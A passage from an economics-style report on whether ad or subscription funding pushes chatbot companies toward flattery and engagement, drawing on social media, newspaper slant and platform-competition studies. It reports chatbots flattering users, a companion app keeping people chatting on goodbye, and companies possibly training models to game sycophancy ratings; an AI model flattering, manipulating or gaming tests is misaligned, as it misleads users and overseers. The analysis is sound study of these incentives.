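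Two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours that also shows ads, produced a different result (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). The first trial filtered comments only after a user had reported them, while the second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them.

| | Browser extension | Nextdoor, 2022 | Nextdoor, 2023–24 |
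|---|---|---|---|
| People | 742 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reduction in exposure | 73% lower average toxicity | 12% fewer views of offensive comments | 95% fewer views of offensive posts |
| Use of the site | 9% less time on Facebook | No significant change in visits | No significant change in visits |
| Ads seen | 27% fewer on Facebook, 6% fewer on Twitter | No significant change | No significant change |

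Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Nextdoor trials were large enough to detect a drop in engagement less than half the size of the average drop in the extension experiment. Nextdoor may have had less hostility to remove, since reported comments made up less than 1% of the comments people saw in the first trial. Its members also use their real names and mainly talk to people who live nearby, so they may visit for different reasons. Whether hostility increases engagement seems to depend on the site, and an ad-funded company can sometimes remove it without losing engagement.

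People using the extension spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on related websites where it hid nothing. A platform that hides the same content may therefore lose some of its audience to competitors that don't.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to see whether those who engage with hostile posts enjoy them. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. When asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts again, participants seemed to want more for a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence was weak. Swearing made no difference to the amount. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining and the post with swearing more entertaining. The same rise in clicks can therefore come from enjoyment or from curiosity about something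 unpleasant.

### An impulsive and a reflective user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains mathematically how a platform can fail its users while trying to please them. It compares the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest had hoped someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as what the person really wants, and an impulsive side, which acts faster. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective side is still interested in the next one. There is also a probability p that the post tempts the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next post without stopping to think. If v is the average value of a post that the reflective side wants and W is the value of spending that time elsewhere,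 then:

average number of posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wants to see. The second part covers the posts they see afterwards because they can't stop. These extra posts take up time and bring no benefit. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
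| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | About 0 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay can't distinguish the second row from the third. Both feeds raise the number of posts from five to eight, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions grow longer until the user's reflective side decides that visiting isn't worth it at all, and one of the platform's heaviest users suddenly quits.

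Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. Compulsive use can therefore arise without advertising, but advertising can give a company a reason not to correct its mistake. An ad-funded company that discovers it is in the third row still earns money from the three unwanted posts, whereas a company that charges a flat fee pays to deliver them and earns nothing extra.

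The model fits some chatbot behaviour well. When a companion app responded to a goodbye by hinting that it had one more thing to say, people stayed in the chat without enjoying it more. Flattery fits less well, because the reflective side may want it too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the chatbot that took their side as objective, and someone who thinks they are getting fair advice has no reason to resist it. Time limits like those in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would help people who know they chat too much, but not people who don't notice the flattery.

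### What happens when the ads disappear

Some of the same researchers also tested how people react to the ads themselves. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, reports an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who mainly used the site in a desktop browser. About one in eight items in their feeds was an ad. After six weeks of observation, a browser extension began to hide most of the ads from one random group. For another group, it replaced each ad with one Facebook had chosen for someone else. Each group had its own control group.

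In one six-week study, hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only about 6%. That increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in two alternative ones. The study also cites an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a similarly weak response when a random 0.5% of all Facebook users saw no ads for nine years.

Ads themselves don't seem to make Facebook compulsive, since people spend slightly more time there without them. If advertising encourages compulsive use, it must do so through what the company chooses to show between the ads. If chatbot users are as tolerant of ads as Facebook's, the fear of losing them may not make a chatbot company limit its ads. Irrelevant ads bothered people more. After 19 weeks, the group that saw ads targeted at other people was spending 13% less time on Facebook than its control group.

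The researchers then used their results to simulate a Facebook that charged a subscription and showed no ads. It made about as much profit as the ad-funded version, but people used it less and got less consumer surplus (the value they receive beyond what they pay). This was mainly because a monthly price puts off far more people than ads do. When the simulation offered both versions, about 17% of users chose to pay, and the overall results hardly changed.

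This is the best evidence here in favour of advertising, but the measure of consumer surplus leaves out most of what critics complain about. The researchers state that it holds the quality of the content constant, so if advertising leads Facebook to promote more hostile posts, the simulation doesn't include that harm. A similar simulation of ChatGPT would hold the honesty of its answers constant under both revenue models, when the dispute is about whether the revenue model affects honesty.

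The researchers based the surplus on how much money people would require to give up Facebook for four weeks. Someone with a strong habit may ask for a lot because stopping would be hard, so some compulsive use probably counts as a benefit. The measure also ignores money people waste on products that don't suit them, which is the main harm in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of naive users.

### Would a subscription platform show different content?

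*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform whose users both read and write posts. In the model, removing extreme posts drives away the people who write them but attracts readers who find such posts unpleasant. A platform funded by ads wants a large audience, while one funded by subscriptions also cares how much each member will pay.

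They find that the ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate, but the subscription platform removes more when it moderates. Better technology for detecting extreme posts always benefits the subscription platform, but not necessarily the ad-funded one. Neither revenue model is clearly better for readers, and a subscription platform may leave extreme posts up if its members like them. The closest parallel among chatbots would be a service whose subscribers pay because it agrees with them.

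Measurements would be more convincing, ideally from a service where some users see ads and others don't. Meta sells an ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram in Europe, and the nine-year experiment randomly assigned some users to see no ads. But the findings that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite from that experiment concern how long people used Facebook and how much they valued it, not whether it ranked posts differently for people who saw no ads. In their own experiment, the extension hid ads only after Facebook had chosen them, so Facebook had no reason to treat those users as ad-free.

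Milli and colleagues' method could answer the question. Researchers could ask paying and non-paying Europeans to install an extension, collect the top posts in each person's feed, and compare them with the most recent posts from the accounts that person follows. If non-paying users' feeds contained more posts that held their attention but that they said they didn't want, advertising would be a plausible cause. The researchers would have to account for other differences between paying and non-paying users, or persuade Meta to give the ad-free version to a random group.

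Finding no difference wouldn't rule out advertising as a cause. Advertising supplies more than 97% of Meta's revenue, so Meta has little financial reason to build a separate ranking system for the few users who pay. Those users may get a feed designed around advertising even though they see no ads. ChatGPT's subscribers could be in the same position.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

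Chatbots most resemble social media in how companies learn from their users. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a person would reply or linger for at least two minutes. Meta trained a model to predict whether someone chatting with one of its AI characters would write again within ten minutes. Both companies used people's behaviour to decide what to show them next, and risked assuming that people were satisfied by whatever tempted them.

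A social media company pays only to select and deliver posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot company has to pay to compute every reply. Suppose a chatbot showed one ad for every eight messages, roughly the rate on Facebook, and earned $6.72 per thousand views, the average US price on Facebook in 2022 that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite. It would earn about 0.08 cents per message. That is far too little to cover a reply that costs 1 cent, but enough to cover one from a small model that costs 0.05 cents. As computing gets cheaper, companies will therefore have less financial reason to keep chats short.

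Social media users also keep one another on the platform. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that some people would prefer that a platform not exist but stay because everyone else is there. A person who gives up ChatGPT may lose a useful tool and a familiar conversational style, but not contact with their friends. Some of the compulsive use of social media may therefore have no equivalent with chatbots.

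The most important difference for sycophancy is that hostile posts on social media come from other users, while a chatbot's flattery comes from the company's own model. In the extension experiment, people who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it. Under Twitter's ranking, anger at other people held attention, but that doesn't tell us what a chatbot would learn to say in a private conversation, where approval may hold it better.

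A social network that wants to reduce hostility has to find it among everything its users write. Nextdoor's first filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because people had already seen many of them before anyone reported them. A chatbot company can change its model before it writes anything, so it can remove flattery more directly than a social network can remove hostility, but it can also increase flattery.

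## What do newspapers and news recommenders show about pleasing readers?

Newspapers, like chatbot companies but unlike social networks, produce most of what their customers read. They have also long earned money from both readers and advertisers, in proportions that have changed over time. If one source of revenue rewards agreeing with readers more than the other does, the history of newspapers may show signs of it.

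Slant is the news counterpart of flattery. It means choosing details that favour one view of a story. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) gives the example of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quote an economist who blames the government. Another could run "Turnaround in Sight", describe the rise as tiny, and quote a strategist who recommends buying shares. Neither would print anything false. A chatbot can flatter someone the same way, by mentioning only the considerations that support what they already want to do.

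### Readers who enjoy being right

Mullainathan and Shleifer's model assumes that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant slant. A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper is:

value of news − c × (report − data)² − a × (report − belief)² − price

Here a measures how much the reader enjoys agreement, and c how much they dislike slant. A newspaper whose readers all share one belief pleases them most by printing a weighted average of that belief and the data:

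report = (a × belief + c × data) ÷ (a + c)

If readers want only information, the newspaper reports the data as they are. Otherwise it slants its reporting, but only part of the way towards what readers believe. This resembles the suggestion that chatbot users prefer a moderate amount of flattery.

Suppose newspapers describe the economy on a scale from −10 (a deep recession) to 10 (a boom). The data justify a 2, and readers care equally about agreement and slant, so a and c are equal.

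| Readers' beliefs | One newspaper | Two competing newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes 10 | Reports 6 | Both report 6 |
| Beliefs spread evenly from −10 to 10 | Reports 1 | One reports −6.5, the other 8.5 |

When readers all agree, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate, because a more accurate paper would please its readers less. When readers disagree, a single newspaper aims for the middle, while two competitors move to opposite sides, each more extreme than any reader. They do this because similar newspapers have to undercut each other's prices, while very different ones can both charge more. A company that owned both papers would still offer two versions, but neither would be more extreme than its most extreme readers.

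The newspapers in this model earn money only from sales to readers, so slant can arise without advertising. Customers can pay for a product because it agrees with them.

Gentzkow and Shapiro offer a different explanation in a separate theoretical paper. In their model, readers want accurate news but can't easily check it, so they treat a report that fits their expectations as a sign of a good newspaper. Newspapers then slant their reports toward those expectations to build a reputation for quality. They slant less when readers get independent evidence of what happened, and competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant.

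Showing people that a chatbot was wrong may not make them leave if they knowingly enjoy agreement, but it should if they mistake agreement for quality. The second theory fits the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who described the chatbot that took their side as objective. It also implies that flattery should be less rewarding in coding, where a program soon fails if the chatbot approved a bad design, than in a family quarrel, where nobody may ever establish who was right. Each theory could be true of different people, or of the same person on different topics.

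### Whose politics do newspapers follow?

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) examined whether newspapers' slant follows the politics of their readers or their owners. It measured the language of 433 US daily newspapers, which accounted for 74% of the country's daily circulation.

They first identified phrases that one party used much more than the other in congressional speeches in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The economists then counted such phrases in each newspaper's coverage that year, leaving out opinion articles where possible. A newspaper scored as more right-wing if its language was closer to that of a Republican member of Congress. The index compares newspapers with one another and can't be used to identify an unbiased one.

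Readers bought newspapers that shared their politics. Within the same local market, right-leaning papers sold better relative to left-leaning ones in postal districts where more political donors gave to Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro used these sales to estimate the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money. The average paper's actual slant was 0.473 on their index, close to its most profitable slant of 0.460. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would have cost a typical paper about 18% of its variable profit, although this estimate is imprecise.

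Newspapers' language also followed local politics. Where George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote was 10 percentage points higher, the local paper's score was about 0.015 further to the right, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Readers' politics explained 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. Owners explained 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the economists accounted for each paper's location and local voting, two newspapers with the same owner were hardly more alike than two with different owners.

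Random error makes up a large part of the index, so readers' politics probably explain more than 22% of the real differences in slant. Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from how many people attended church regularly between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have influenced much. The relationship between politics and slant was about the same using these predictions.

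These results support the theory that newspapers profit from agreeing with readers, but they don't show which source of revenue made this profitable. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017) reports that advertising's share of US newspapers' revenue fell from 82% in 2000 to 65% over the following decade and a half. The papers in the study therefore probably earned most of their money from advertisers. But advertisers paid to reach readers, so a newspaper that lost readers by disagreeing with them lost income from both groups. A chatbot company that sells both subscriptions and ads is in a similar position if flattery brings users back.

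### What happened when advertising revenue changed

A newspaper that gains or loses advertising is a better test of the incentives each source of revenue creates. Angelucci and Cagé studied such a change in France, where the government announced in 1967 that it would allow advertising on television. National newspapers depended heavily on ads for big brands, which could now move to television. Local newspapers carried more classified ads and ads for local businesses, so the economists used them as a comparison group. Television programmes changed little at the time, so it is unlikely that readers simply lost interest in newspapers.

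Compared with local papers, the national papers lost 24% of their advertising revenue. They cut their number of journalists by 21% but printed as much news as before. They also lowered subscription prices by 11%, kept the single-copy price the same, and sold about the same number of copies in total. There is weaker evidence that their readers became less educated and less affluent.

The explanation is that each reader had become less valuable. Suppose a journalist costs 42,000 francs a year and attracts 1,000 readers, each of whom brings in 25 francs from sales and 20 from advertisers. Those readers bring in 45,000 francs, so hiring the journalist is profitable. If advertising income falls by 24%, they bring in only 40,200 francs, and the newspaper is better off without the journalist.

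The national papers therefore carried less original reporting. Angelucci and Cagé didn't measure slant, so the papers could have become more agreeable, less agreeable or neither. Their result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot company with less advertising will serve its users better, since it may spend less on its model. Better answers usually require more research or computing, while flattery requires almost none. A company whose users become less valuable might therefore cut quality and keep the flattery, though no one has used these data to test this in newspapers or chatbots.

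Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, studied the opposite change. In September 2007, the Chinese web portal Sina unexpectedly announced that it would place ads on blogs and give participating bloggers half the revenue. Advertisers paid per view, and bloggers initially earned about 69 US cents per thousand views. Sun and Zhu compared 4,200 bloggers who joined with 26,974 who didn't, using 4.4 million posts.

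After joining, bloggers increased the share of popular content on their blogs by about 13 percentage points relative to the other blogs. About half of the increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and salacious topics. The increase didn't fade over the period studied. It was largest among moderately popular bloggers, perhaps because the most popular ones already wrote about such subjects.

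The posts also improved on Sun and Zhu's measures of quality. Bloggers chose whether to join, so those who did may already have been planning to seek a larger audience, but several statistical methods that allow for this gave similar results. Advertising thus made the blogs more popular and apparently better, but served readers with unusual interests less well. It didn't necessarily make the blogs more agreeable, because a blogger can attract a large audience with a post about a film star's divorce without telling any readers that they are right.

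The longest-running change took place in the United States in the 19th century, when most newspapers were officially affiliated with a political party. The parties supported their papers with public money, for example by paying them to print new local laws. Brooklyn allowed up to $100,000 for this (roughly $1.5 million in 2000 dollars), divided among four official partisan newspapers. Party officials also told members they had a duty to subscribe, even if the paper was expensive. In return, the newspapers had to support the party's decisions.

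Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, used data on 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885 to test whether advertising helped them become independent of political parties. Where advertising was one standard deviation more profitable, a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent. New newspapers were also more likely to start out independent where advertising was more profitable.

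Something else, such as a change in a town's politics, might have made both advertising more profitable and newspapers more independent. Petrova therefore looked at Massachusetts towns that had restricted outdoor advertising, many of them after a scandal over a patent medicine ad painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. The restrictions made newspaper ads more valuable for reasons unrelated to politics, and more profitable advertising again led to more independent newspapers.

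Petrova says that independent and partisan papers differed mainly in how much control a party had, not in the size of their bias, so advertising didn't necessarily make newspapers less slanted. Independent editors could print whatever they wanted, including what readers wanted to hear. Among weeklies, which made up about 90% of the sample, independent papers had smaller circulations than partisan ones.

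The change was therefore mainly in who controlled newspapers. Advertising gave them an alternative to a single powerful patron, which reduced something close to sponsor steering in chatbots. It may have had no effect on the newspaper equivalent of sycophancy. The party papers also show that subscribers don't always demand balance, since many knowingly paid for a newspaper that would support their side.

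Paywalls, which make people pay to read a website's articles, shifted newspapers' revenue from advertising toward subscriptions. By 2019, *The New York Times* earned twice as much from subscriptions as from advertising. But neither that figure nor a rise in subscriptions after a paywall shows whether readers are paying for better reporting or for articles that agree with them. To separate the two, a study has to measure both the quality of the articles and their slant, for example by using Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrases to measure slant. It also has to compare papers that introduced a paywall with similar ones that didn't.

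### An algorithm against an editor

A newspaper can also please readers by changing which articles each of them sees. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested this for more than 20 weeks on the home page of a major German news site. Some visitors saw the articles in an order chosen by a human editor. Others saw the same first three articles, but an algorithm chose the fourth by predicting which remaining article each person was most likely to click.

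On average, the algorithm increased clicks on the fourth article by about 4%. The increase was 18.5% for people who had visited 50 times, but for people with little history on the site, the algorithm did worse than the editor. It also did worse on days with surprising news, and during a week when a programming error stopped it from receiving new data about individual readers. In a later version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%.

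The algorithm also concentrated people's clicks in fewer categories of news, and this effect grew as they visited more often. It was stronger among people who had already read a narrow range of news and, for political news, among those with more extreme views or less political knowledge.

The algorithm selected articles by category, so someone who clicked on sport would get more sport, whatever the articles said about their team. Their reading could therefore become narrower without them seeing more opinions they shared. The algorithm made the page more pleasing only if clicks indicate pleasure, and people also click on unpleasant things out of curiosity.

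The experiment is more useful as evidence of how personal data improve recommendations. The algorithm beat the editor only when it had a lot of data about a reader, and it needed recent data to keep its advantage. A chatbot with a memory collects such data in every conversation, including people's opinions, worries and reactions to earlier answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make a model more sycophantic. A chatbot can also use this information to change what it writes, whereas the news algorithm could only choose among existing articles.

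### Predicting who will still subscribe in three years

Clicks are easy to measure, but a subscription newspaper cares more about whether readers will still be paying in a few years, and it can't wait that long to evaluate every decision. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, developed with *The Boston Globe*, for evaluating decisions without that wait. Chatbot companies face the same problem when they test a new model for only a week.

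The researchers first used the newspaper's past records to learn how long-term revenue from subscribers related to their first six months of payments and reading, and to characteristics such as where they lived. They then ran an experiment in August 2018 with about 45,000 digital subscribers. They cut the price for some of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. After six months, they predicted the long-term revenue from each person and used the predictions to decide which kinds of subscriber should get a discount in future.

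When the researchers later checked the method against actual long-term revenue, the rule based on predictions did about as well as one based on the actual results, and better than one based only on short-term measures. In July 2019, they used the method in a second experiment with 95,000 subscribers, which added other offers such as a $20 gift card and a thank-you email. They estimate that the two experiments together increased revenue by $4 million to $5 million over three years.

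Yang and colleagues changed the price subscribers paid but not the articles they read, so their results don't show what kind of journalism keeps subscribers. A chatbot company could still use the same method to judge a model by its predicted effect on renewals instead of by daily visits. This would be consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the April 2025 GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

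The method works only if people's early behaviour captures all the ways a change affects later revenue. Suppose a chatbot company finds that subscribers who visit on five more days a month are worth $14 more, because most of them visit often when they find the product useful. If a new model brings people back on five more days a month by flattering them, the company would still predict $14 more per subscriber. That will be too high if people tire of the flattery after a year, or too low if they become dependent on it. The company could correct the error by following a random group of users for longer, as the *Globe* researchers did to check their predictions.

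Even a perfect prediction of revenue wouldn't measure satisfaction, since some subscribers keep paying because they forget to cancel. Attempts to keep customers can also remind them that they are free to leave. Yang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a telecommunications company contacted customers to stop them from leaving, which led more of them to leave.

Yang and colleagues treat the cost of serving digital subscribers as negligible. So if frequent use predicts renewal, a newspaper has even more reason than a chatbot company to encourage it.

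### One version for a town, another for each person

A newspaper slants its reports for its readers as a group. If a town's only newspaper moves to the right to please most of its readers, it annoys those on the left and may lose them. A chatbot can agree with each user separately, so it can please one without displeasing another. A supporter and an opponent of a new tax can ask the same chatbot about it, and both can come away feeling they were right.

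Mullainathan and Shleifer's example can be extended to a chatbot that gives each user the answer that pleases them most, although their paper didn't model personalised news. As before, the data justify a 2, beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and people care equally about agreement and slant.

| | Told to someone who believes 10 | Told to someone who believes −10 | Average distance from the data | Result of consulting both sources |
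|---|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Two competing newspapers | 8.5 | −6.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Two personalised chatbots | 6 | −4 | 2.6 | No change |

In this example, the chatbots are much less slanted on average than the competing newspapers. Each chatbot can serve people with both moderate and extreme views, so it doesn't have to slant toward one side to distinguish itself from its competitor. Each user is in effect a separate audience with a single belief, and for such an audience the model predicts that competition will lower the price without changing the slant.

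Readers can correct for slant more easily when newspapers slant in opposite directions. If one paper leaves out good news and another leaves out bad news, someone who reads both can recover all the facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does, because newspapers print different things for different readers. Reading two papers that slant the same way is no better than reading the less slanted one. Asking two sycophantic chatbots has the same problem, since both will lean towards what the person already thinks, and the second answer will seem to confirm the first.

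Users can partly get around this by asking the question again from the other side. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister could open a new conversation and describe the quarrel as she would. If the chatbot now takes the sister's side, the user learns that its first answer depended on who was asking, and may also learn what that answer left out. This works only if the chatbot doesn't remember the user and the user can describe the other side fairly. People who believe they already have a neutral opinion also have little reason to try it.

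Newspapers are also easier than chatbots for outsiders to check. Gentzkow and Shapiro could search the published text of hundreds of newspapers, and any resident can see how the local paper covers the mayor. A chatbot's answers are private and differ from person to person, so an auditor who asks questions from only one account will miss much of the agreement that other users receive. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask the same questions while posing as people with different beliefs and compare the answers.

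## Can competition, pricing or company promises correct the incentive?

Someone who gets bad advice from one chatbot can open another within a minute. If enough people do this, flattery will lose a company more money than it earns, whatever its revenue model. But people will only leave if they compare chatbots and recognise which one served them better.

Many heavy users already have several chatbots to compare. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82% had used two or more in the previous six months, and 53% had used three or more. The researchers recruited mostly through technology forums and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used AI daily, so the figures for the general public are probably lower. Habit also seems to affect ratings, as people whose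 first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor.

### How competition between biased companies can help

Users may get good advice even if every company is biased, as long as the companies are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults chatbots that each favour a different drug maker. Suppose drug A gives half of all patients 10 points of benefit and the other half 6, while drug B does the reverse. Each maker cares about patients' health but also gains 6 points whenever the doctor prescribes its drug.

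If the doctor relies on a chatbot that always recommends drug A, patients gain 8 points on average. Maker B also gets those 8 points, but nothing more, because nobody uses its drug. If maker B released an honest chatbot, the doctor would switch to it and patients would gain 10 points. Half of them would get drug B, so maker B would receive those 10 points plus 3 from the use of its drug, or 13 in total. The biased chatbot therefore can't keep its place in the market.

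This works because the makers' biases cancel out. One of them always gets the 6-point bonus, so the bonus adds 3 points to their average payoff whichever drug the doctor prescribes, and only the patients' health changes that average. More generally, some weighted average of the companies' interests must come close to the user's own. If the two never differ by more than ε, a user who picks the best single chatbot does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned one. The paper also has guarantees for users who consult every chatbot before deciding, but these need further assumptions about what users can learn from the conversations.

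The biases behind sycophancy may not cancel out across companies. If every company gained 6 points when a person relied on a chatbot instead of a friend, the average would have the same bias, and no company would have a reason to correct it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, all 54 models flattered users on average.

Collina and colleagues tested their condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one set of instructions. A weighted average of these judgements matched the original instructions better than any single version did, and they found a similar pattern in people's answers to opinion polls. The tests covered differences in judgement but not differences in companies' financial interests, which may be much smaller.

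*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by four of the same researchers, considers many users who want different things. If companies can give each user a different version of their chatbot, they compete for each user separately. Under a similar condition on the companies' interests, every user then does about as well as with a perfectly aligned chatbot that knows only what all the companies know.

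If each company has to offer every user the same version of its chatbot, the guarantee can fail. A company may withhold information because some users would act on it in ways the company dislikes, even though withholding it makes the chatbot worse for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, all the chatbots tell users almost nothing useful. A stronger condition and some further assumptions restore the guarantee.

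Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make a chatbot more sycophantic, a drawback of personalisation that the model leaves out. In both papers, Collina and colleagues also assume that users can work out how much each chatbot benefits them. If the doctor instead chose the chatbot that most often agreed with the first diagnosis, the drug makers would compete to make their chatbots agree with it.

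### Why competition can make services more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free services that earn more the longer people use them and can choose how addictive to be. A more addictive service gives users less value overall but makes each further minute more attractive. One of the paper's examples is the loot box, which awards random virtual items in some video games.

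The following example uses one of their formulas with invented dollar amounts. If someone spends a hours a day on a service with addictiveness d, then:

monthly value = $10 × (1 − e^(d − a))

If a service isn't addictive at all, an hour a day is worth $6.32 a month and two hours are worth $8.65. Suppose the person always has exactly two hours a day for such services.

| Market | Addictiveness | Value to the user | Total price | Net benefit |
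|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free service | 0 | $8.65 | $0 | $8.65 |
| Two free services | 0.51 | $7.75 | $0 | $7.75 |
| One paid service | 0 | $8.65 | $8.65 | $0 |
| Two paid services | 0 | $12.64 | $7.99 | $4.65 |

A single free service already gets both of the user's hours, so it gains nothing by becoming more addictive. Two services can take time from each other, so both become more addictive until the user is about to drop one. Each ends up with one hour, as it would have if neither had become addictive, but the user has lost almost $5 of value.

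The user in the example is better off with the two free services than with the two paid ones, even though a company that charges a fixed price earns nothing from extra minutes and so has no reason to make its service addictive. In both cases, the companies take as much as they can without losing the user. A user who drops one free service can spend both hours on the other and still get $7.75. A user who drops one paid service gets $8.65 of value from the other but pays about $4 for it, which leaves $4.65. An addictive service makes a second hour more rewarding, so the user gains more by dropping its competitor, and the companies have to leave the user with more.

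The result is different if people can easily find more time. A single free service then gains from being addictive, and may become so addictive that it is barely worth using. A competitor helps because people can refuse to use the worse service. It is unclear which case describes chatbots better. A programmer may have a fixed amount of work to hand over, while a lonely person may talk for as long as the conversation stays interesting.

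Using several chatbots may also protect people less than it seems to. In this model, if people could join only one service, they would choose one that isn't addictive, and companies would have to compete on quality. When people join several services and divide their time among them, as most people in Awan and colleagues' survey did, companies make their services addictive.

The model probably makes subscriptions look safer than they are. In the model, users know how addictive a service is before they join, and they pay once. A real subscription company can also profit from customers who find it hard to cancel.

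*If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) models competition between a paid platform and a free one. Some users like the free platform more as it becomes more addictive, and the rest like it less. If 20% of users like addictive design and the content is good enough, the two platforms split the other 80% equally, giving the free platform 60% of the market and the paid one 40%. In one numerical example, competition from the paid platform lowers the free platform's addictiveness from 2.5 to 1.5.

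The paid platform never attracts the 20% who like addictive design, who may be the people most at risk. It also struggles if people prefer the platform with more users, as they often do on social media. That matters less for chatbots, since people don't need their friends to use the same one. But Bhargava assumes that the paid platform isn't addictive, so the model shows how such a platform would affect its competitor, not whether charging a fee would keep a company from making its product addictive.

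### When flattery passes for quality

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, people recognise an addictive service and can refuse to join it. Flattery is harder to recognise, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook it for objectivity. The two most persistent complaints in Awan and colleagues' survey were invented facts and excessive content filtering, both of which a user can notice in a single answer. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of newspapers, honesty improves a company's reputation only if people eventually learn the truth. People often don't learn the truth about personal advice, so someone other than the user would have to measure its honesty.

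Published tests such as Conlon and Schwardmann's can provide some of this information. A newspaper or consumer group could turn the results into a rating that people could check before subscribing.

A company could improve such a rating by training its model on scenarios like those in the test, yet leave it just as flattering elsewhere. The rating also may not reflect how people experience the model, because researchers often test through the API, without the memory and instructions that consumer products such as ChatGPT add. Average scores can hide harm to a small group, as they did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

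A better test would use new, secret scenarios in the consumer product, on accounts with several weeks of memory. It would describe each quarrel once from each side and count how often the chatbot sided with whoever was asking. It would also need to penalise needless disagreement, since a chatbot that contradicted everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. Even a reliable rating might not hurt a flattering chatbot's sales much, because some people want the validation.

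Businesses can test models more easily than consumers can. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which most organisations used several models at once. A software firm can give each model the same flawed plan, see which ones object, and send its work to the best. Payment per completed task makes the comparison even easier. If the AI company sells the same model to consumers, they may benefit too. But a firm that tests how a model reviews code won't find out how it responds to someone who wants to cut off contact with their brother. The AI company can also give its consumer chatbot different instructions, and business buyers have little reason to publish their results.

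The best-known public rankings of chatbots may reward flattery. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them, and their votes determine the models' ratings. Hiding the names removes the influence of brands, but voters still judge replies by how much they like them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when the user was wrong about morals or relationships, Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points.

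Ignoring ties, that is a win rate of about 62%, or a lead of 83 points on the usual chess rating scale. If only one vote in 20 concerned such a claim, the lead in the overall ranking would be about 4 points. A company competing for first place might still want those 4 points, and it could gain many more in a ranking based only on personal advice. The site could reduce this reward by publishing a sycophancy score beside each rating.

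### What company promises cover

A company can also try to earn trust by giving up a source of revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for. The company argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often.

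Subscriptions also give Anthropic a reason to want people to return, and most of its revenue rises with use. The pledge removes an incentive to steer people towards sponsors, but Anthropic can still profit from flattery through renewals and metered use. It contains no limit on sycophancy and no promise to ignore return visits when choosing a model.

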